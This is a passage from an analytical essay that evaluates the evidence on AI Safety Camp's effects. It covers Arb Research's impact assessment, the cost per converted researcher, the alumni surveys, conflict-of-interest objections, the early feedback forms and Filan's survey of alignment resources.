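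Counting software is even less useful for theory, because a team that proves something has no reason to write any. Counting posts is biased toward conceptual teams, which can publish several without settling anything. Counting grants seems fairer to theorists, who did well on that measure, but it mainly favors people who want to leave their jobs.

Kwa suggested a better measure than any of these: the value of all the research that recent alumni go on to do. He argued that a few people produce most of the value, so an average over participants would hide their contributions. Under this measure, the Modularity team's output would include Bushnaq's later work, which a count of papers at the end of the camp leaves out. Using it would require judging the quality of research on dozens of subjects and guessing how much of it would have happened without the camp, which Kwa said he did not have time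 to try.

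## What the alumni surveys and the impact assessment measured

Counting papers and grants misses people who learned something at the camp and did their best work later. To find out how many such people there were, AI Safety Camp paid the research firm Arb $10,000. In January 2024, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin estimated in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* that 5 to 10 percent of participants had become AI safety researchers because of the camp, at a cost of roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher. The assessment is the most systematic evidence on the camp's effects, but it has no specific findings on theoretical projects.

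### Why Arb counted people

Holton and Yagudin started from a formula like the ones economists use to explain growth:

field productivity = researchers × effort × productivity per researcher × allocation.

The impact assessment argued that a short program probably can't permanently change how hard people work, how good they are, or their allocation, which is how well the field matches them to projects on a scale from 0 to 1. It added that all three have upper limits, while the number of researchers does not. It therefore set out to measure conversion, which is when the camp leads someone to become an AI safety researcher who otherwise would not have.

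The argument about limits is weaker than it looks, because raising any factor in a product by 10 percent raises the result by 10 percent, and a ceiling only matters once a field gets close to it. AI safety researchers disagree about which questions are worth asking, so allocation is probably far from perfect. In theoretical work, finding a better question may be much of what someone gains from three months on a project, and a count of converts doesn't measure this.

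Holton and Yagudin also assumed that established researchers gain nothing from the camp. A commenter from MATS, the full-time mentoring program, objected that several MATS alumni credited the camp with helping them learn to lead research, and that a shortage of good research leads was the field's main bottleneck. Holton agreed that this deserved a follow-up. The omission matters more now that about thirty people practice leading a project in each edition.

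### From 101 participants to eight

Arb sent a survey to participants of all past camps and got 24 responses, about 10 percent of the 249 participants it counted. (The organizers count 251.) Two Arb researchers also looked up the careers of 101 people from the 4th, 5th and 6th editions, which were all remote and took place long enough ago that later careers were visible.

Holton and Yagudin looked for people among the 101 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or work that followed from it. Twenty-one people qualified. They then removed everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight who had plausibly changed careers because of the camp.

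In the survey, four people called the camp pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Eight more said it nudged them in a direction they were already going. People with strong feelings are more likely to answer surveys, so Holton and Yagudin also calculated the rate assuming the camp had converted none of the non-respondents. The 95 percent intervals in the table are additions to their figures and cover only the effect of small samples.

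| Measure | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First publication after the camp | 21 of 101 | 20.8% | 14% to 30% |
| Plausible change of career | 8 of 101 | 7.9% | 4% to 15% |
| Called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% | 7% to 36% |
| The same, if no silent participant converted | 4 of 249 | 1.6% | a floor, so none |

The floor is too low even by Arb's own evidence, since the eight tracked people alone would be 3.2 percent of 249.

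Holton preferred the 7.9 percent figure and gave a 70 percent probability that the camp, if run as before, would convert 5 to 10 percent of its participants. This is slightly overconfident, because for someone with no prior opinion about the rate, eight cases in 101 make it about 63 percent likely that the true rate is in that range. That calculation assumes that all eight people needed the camp and that future editions will resemble the 4th to 6th. A range of 4 to 15 percent is safer.

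Arb also had no comparison group. People who apply to the camp are already interested in AI safety, and some of the eight would probably have published without the camp. Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help, and the 10th edition, with 405 applications, must have had many of them. Without that comparison, the number depends on Arb's reading of eight careers. In the number's favor, Holton had expected virtually everyone to be heading into AI safety anyway, and was surprised by how many clear changes of direction he found.

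The report also contains some careless mistakes. Holton and Yagudin count four survey respondents who called the camp pivotal, then discuss "the 5 survey respondents" who did. They give 48 of 101 as 48.5 percent, when it is 47.5. They put the cost of a new researcher at $12,000 to $30,000 in the summary and at about $40,000 later, without explaining the change. These mistakes don't change the conclusion much (five of 24 would be 21 percent).

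### What a new researcher costs

Holton and Yagudin divided the organizers' proposed yearly budgets of $60,000 to $300,000 by the number of converts they expected among 100 participants. The table includes their conversion rates as well as the wider range.

| Yearly budget | 4% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $15,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| $300,000 | $75,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

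The $12,000 in Arb's summary combines the small budget with the low conversion rate, and the $30,000 combines the large budget with the high rate. These are reasonable middle values, but donors usually know which budget they are funding. On Arb's figures, the small version costs $6,000 to $12,000 per convert, and the large version, which includes stipends, costs $30,000 to $60,000. The small version is the better value unless stipends and extra staff raise the conversion rate fivefold. The organizers quoted the summary's range in their fundraising appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, and called it preliminary.

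The estimate looks better with the two larger budgets that Ellen gave in *11th edition of AI Safety Camp*. Assuming four people per project and a 5 to 10 percent conversion rate, the cost per convert would be $4,000 to $8,000 for 25 projects without stipends and about $19,000 to $38,000 for 40 projects with stipends.

These sums leave out the participants' own time. A hundred people working 120 hours each put in 12,000 hours, or 1,200 to 2,400 hours per convert. According to Arb, the Long-Term Future Fund pays people training themselves in AI safety an average of $53,000 a year, or about $26.50 an hour. At that rate, the unpaid time behind each convert is worth $32,000 to $64,000, several times what the small version costs a donor. The true cost is lower, though not zero, because many participants would otherwise have spent those evenings on something they valued less, and most learn something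 even if they don't convert.

Holton and Yagudin compared the camp with other ways of getting researchers. A researcher costs the Long-Term Future Fund about $80,000 a year, and a graduate student costs the US government about $60,000. Holton and Yagudin called the camp a "push" that helps people reach the next stage and salaries a "pull" that rewards them for getting there. They tentatively preferred funding the camp to funding a typical existing project.

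The MATS commenter called it a false equivalence to compare the cost of producing a researcher with the cost of employing one, since researchers must be produced before they can be employed. A convert who then needs a year of paid training costs another $53,000. The commenter thought that training and mentorship, rather than money, usually limited the number of new researchers. Holton agreed that the programs complement each other, and he and Yagudin had said that new researchers would not help if the field lacked the money to employ them.

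The same commenter said that MATS mostly aims to get people into research sooner than they would have managed alone. Arb's method does not count this. In its survey, eight people reported a nudge and four a conversion. If a conversion is worth ten years of research and a nudge one year, counting the nudges would raise the total by 20 percent, from 40 years to 48. Linda Linsefors objected to the idea of a pipeline. She said that people join the camp at every stage, and that someone who had led a project in the previous edition was now a team member in another.

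Such figures are sensitive to their assumptions. A reader asked how the camp compared with other programs in a model that counts "quality-adjusted" years of research. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had used the model for its own courses. Holton assumed that each convert cost $30,000 and would do ten years of research, which comes to 333 years per million dollars. The reader replied that the model discounts the future by 20 percent a year, so even an endless career is worth only five years, and that it values an engineer at a tenth of a scientist. Holton then reduced the ten years to 4.5, assumed that half of the converts became scientists, ignored the engineers and got about 75 years per million dollars. He added that a three-year delay before a convert starts contributing would halve that figure.

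Such a discount rate especially reduces the estimated value of theoretical work that takes a long time. By the same formula, a result that arrives after 32 months, the time the first camp's team needed for its paper on Newcomblike environments, keeps 55 percent of its value.

### How little the assessment reveals about theory

Holton and Yagudin did not separate participants by kind of project, and the sample would have been too small for a reliable comparison anyway. Suppose a quarter of the 101 participants, about 25, had worked on theory. At the overall conversion rate of 7.9 percent, about two of them would be expected to convert, and there would be a 13 percent chance that none did. If four of the eight converts had come from that quarter, theory participants would have converted at about twice the overall rate. But a split at least that favorable to theory would still happen about one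 time in ten if the kind of project made no difference.

An evaluator would need about 260 participants from theoretical projects, and as many from other projects, to reliably detect a conversion rate twice as high in the theoretical group (16 percent against 8). The teams listed for the 10th edition included 16 theorists, and at that rate it would take about 16 editions to reach 260.

The test also suits theory projects poorly because it ignores publications that follow from the camp project. This favours people who start something new after the camp over those who continue with their lead's question. Alfred Harwood, for example, stayed with Alex Altair's group, although he joined in the 9th edition and so was not in Arb's sample. If Arb applied its rule strictly, any paper of his on the agent structure problem would not count. His physics PhD might also have excluded him, depending on what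 counts as a related field.

Counting publications also leaves out posts. Holton and Yagudin found that 67 of the 101 had written something about AI or AI safety, including posts on LessWrong, but only 48 had a publication. The other 19 apparently wrote only in less formal places, where much of agent foundations and most conceptual work appears. Nobody knows how many of the 19 were theorists, but any bias is likely to be against theory. Participants in the 6th edition, held in early 2022, also had less than two years to publish before the assessment came out.

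On the other hand, the test is too generous because a first publication on AI could be an ordinary machine learning paper with no connection to safety. Holton and Yagudin corrected for this only when they narrowed the 21 people to eight.

The impact assessment did not judge research quality, because alignment may have no solution and it is often unclear whether work helps safety or AI capabilities more. That is reasonable for a small study with researchers from many fields, but quality is most of what a funder wants to know about theoretical work.

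None of the people they named as typical or outstanding converts is an agent-foundations researcher. They singled out Fabien Roger, then at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, then at the open research group EleutherAI. Both are known mainly for experiments on AI models. Lucius Bushnaq began with a theoretical question about modularity but moved into interpretability. The organizers' list of later positions, which Arb quotes, includes at least 47 jobs, internships, scholarships and founding roles. Only one, an internship, is at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organization on the list best known for agent foundations. Few employers hire people for agent-foundations work, so a low count would be likely even if the camp trained theorists well.

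The three editions Arb tracked predate the project-lead model. Editions have since grown while the staff has shrunk, so each participant probably gets much less of the organizers' attention now. A good lead may make up for this, but Arb's data don't show whether that happens.

### Who paid, and whether to pool the editions

Thomas Kwa objected that the assessment was not independent because the organizers had commissioned it. Another commenter thought this mattered a lot, because people rarely publicly criticize those who pay them. An organizer answered that the payment was a one-off and Arb could not expect more work, whatever it found. The commenter replied that people still feel indebted to their clients and expect to meet them again.

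Besides the fee, Arb is connected to the camp through its directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, who are both alumni. Holton and Yagudin added a note about this after publication. Leech stood back and gave the main role to Holton, who had no ties to the camp, but Yagudin is an author, and both directors and the camp's organizers could comment on the draft. Leech is also one of the survey respondents who called the camp pivotal. Holton and Yagudin may have left him out of the four and forgotten to leave him out later, but they don't say so.

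Ellen advised readers to take the report "with a grain of salt" and to look for unsound premises. Linsefors said that she and Ellen had asked for an honest evaluation to test their own beliefs, and that so far nothing in it had surprised them.

Bias could most easily have entered through the judgment that reduced 21 people to eight and the choice of which costs to put in the summary. The reduction was unfavorable to the client, since Holton and Yagudin could have stopped at 20.8 percent. They also chose middle costs for the summary, leaving out the most favorable figure, $6,000. Readers can redo most of the arithmetic, but nobody can check whether the right eight people were counted without the list of names.

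Another reader thought it was a mistake to lump the camps together, since their format, leadership and participants differed so much. Holton agreed, and said he therefore trusted the data from the 4th to 6th editions more than the survey, which covered all the camps. Leech added that the results probably don't generalize to in-person camps. The three remote editions were also quite different from each other, since established mentors proposed the projects only in the 6th. Holton and Yagudin did not give results by edition, and the eight converts would average fewer than three per edition.

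Kwa's point that a few people produce most of the value is also an objection to counting converts. Suppose one convert in 50 does as much good as 50 ordinary ones. A group of eight converts then has a 15 percent chance of including such a person. Most samples the size of Arb's would understate the camp's value by about half, and a few would greatly overstate it. Linsefors agreed that this was important. She said the camp did have some very successful alumni, but she was less certain how many of them would have succeeded without it.

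### Feedback forms from the first two camps

The organizers collected feedback forms at or just after the end of both ten-day camps in 2018. The results are less useful for judging careers, but they provide some evidence about remote work because the participants had prepared online before they met. *What is the AI Safety Camp?* describes the preparation for the second camp, held in Loutí near Prague, as seven weeks in online study groups of three to five people. The organizers received 20 forms from the first camp, on Gran Canaria, and 21 from the second. The ratings are averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

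| Question | First camp | Second camp |
|---|---|---|
| The camp as a whole | 4.75 | 4.76 |
| The ten days of research in person | 4.50 | 4.48 |
| The online preparation | 3.59 | 3.33 |
| How teams found topics | 4.17 | 3.19 |
| How people formed teams | 3.39 | 3.95 |

The online preparation scored about a point lower than the time in person at both camps. At the second camp, two people found the preparation too intense and ten found it not intense enough. One participant complained that it was "hard to do math over the internet". Others described teams that lost momentum because members were traveling or busy, and nobody felt responsible for getting things moving. They suggested small mandatory deliverables and regular calls.

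These seven weeks of preparation resemble the present camp more closely than the ten-day camp does, since people worked part-time and online alongside other commitments. The forms don't provide enough information to separate the effect of distance from the effect of having no clear leader, a problem the project-lead model has since addressed. Participants may also have rated the preparation low just because they enjoyed the camp itself so much.

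Three comments suggest what meeting in person was good for. One person's best moment in Loutí was proving their team's theorem. Another found diminishing returns after three days and thought that meeting in person had been vital for reaching a common understanding but not for doing the work, though they expected programming projects to be different. A third thought that people on projects without code should work individually and meet regularly for feedback. If they were right, a short meeting at the start might give a remote theory team much of what it lacks, but three comments are weak evidence.

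The score for finding topics fell by one point between the camps. One participant in Loutí blamed proposals that described an interesting area but not what the group wanted to accomplish, and suggested that organizers require a research question before anyone chose a team. The current application process works roughly this way.

Almost everyone at both camps was happy with them, as most participants in a good summer school are. Enthusiasm at the end of ten days among friendly people is weak evidence of lasting benefit.

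### Filan's survey of alignment resources

*Takeaways from a survey on AI alignment resources* (Filan, 2022) provides an independent comparison. Daniel Filan hosts a podcast on AI risk and wanted to know how useful it was. In June and July 2022, he asked people which of 24 resources (mostly courses, books, podcasts and programs) they had spent more than 30 minutes on. They rated each from 0 (not at all useful) to 4 (extremely useful), and 99 people gave ratings. Filan had others promote the survey so that his own involvement would not be obvious.

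AI Safety Camp had the highest average score of any resource, 3.4 with a standard error of 0.2. Conversations with alignment researchers scored 3.1 and an introductory course 3.0. Among people whose job was technical alignment research, the camp scored 3.7 and the next resource 3.2. Both leads are modest, about one standard error of the difference.

The camp must also have had few raters. Filan multiplied each resource's average rating by its number of raters to get a total score, and listed only the highest totals. The camp is not on the list for all respondents, where everything left out scored 85 or less, so at most 25 people can have rated it. Among paid researchers the cutoff was 19, so at most five of them can have rated it. A single lukewarm rating would have removed much of the camp's lead in that group.

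Respondents were less eager to recommend the camp to newcomers. Paid researchers ranked it fifth for a friend new to the field who hadn't read widely, behind the introductory course, Rob Miles's videos on AI safety, a book and another podcast. People trying to enter the field ranked it fourth, and their average rating of 3 meant they were 60 to 80 percent likely to recommend it. This fits the high usefulness score, since the camp requires an application and three months of work, far more than watching a video, and can be excellent for participants but a poor first step.

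Filan later said that it was hard to draw firm conclusions because of who chose to answer and how vague some of the questions were. He also noted that a few people using and liking a resource doesn't show that others would like it. The scores are not adjusted for time, so a participant who spent 120 hours on the camp and rated it 3.5 may have gained less per hour than someone who spent ten hours on a book and rated it 2.6. Because he asked in mid-2022, the ratings cover the first six editions, half of which took place in person.

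### What alumni report

In Arb's survey, 14 of the 20 respondents who answered had listed their camp project on later applications, and two thought it had been crucial for getting a grant or a job in AI safety. About 30 percent gave the highest rating when asked how much the camp had helped their career. The median respondent had been in contact with five people from the camp afterwards. Seventeen of the 24 respondents were working on AI safety, at least as a side project, and one had left the field. Very few reported bad experiences, which mostly involved badly organized teams or projects that went poorly. The details are not public because Arb promised not to publish anecdotes without permission.

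One alumnus who commented on the assessment had quit a job and spent four months on the camp project and on learning. The project's mentors spent much of their time on EleutherAI's online forum, so the alumnus did too. The alumnus later took an introductory course, attended MATS twice and worked for a year as an independent researcher on a grant. It is hard to say how much the camp contributed to this career, and MATS could also take credit for it.

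Ellen counted six alumni at Apollo Research, including both founders. That is a lot for one small organization, but people tend to hire those they already know, so the six are not independent cases. Alumni who praise the camp online mostly stayed in AI safety, and someone who left disappointed has little reason to read a fundraising page. The one participant who told Linsefors they regretted joining is therefore more informative than a single complaint would normally be. That participant attended the 8th edition, which had 52 participants by Kwa's count, and others may have felt the same without telling Linsefors.

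Arb was supposed to write a second report. Linsefors had asked it to interview the most successful alumni about how much the camp had mattered to them, which would have addressed Kwa's objection about heavy tails. Arb was also going to ask people who had attended several programs which ones had helped them, and the organizers hoped to learn how remote and in-person camps compared. The report does not seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

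Holton had also wanted to repeat the tracking for the 8th edition, the first with the project-lead model fully in place. Its participants have now had more than three years to publish, longer than the first camp's team needed for its Newcomblike paper, so even the slower theorists should have publications to count by now.
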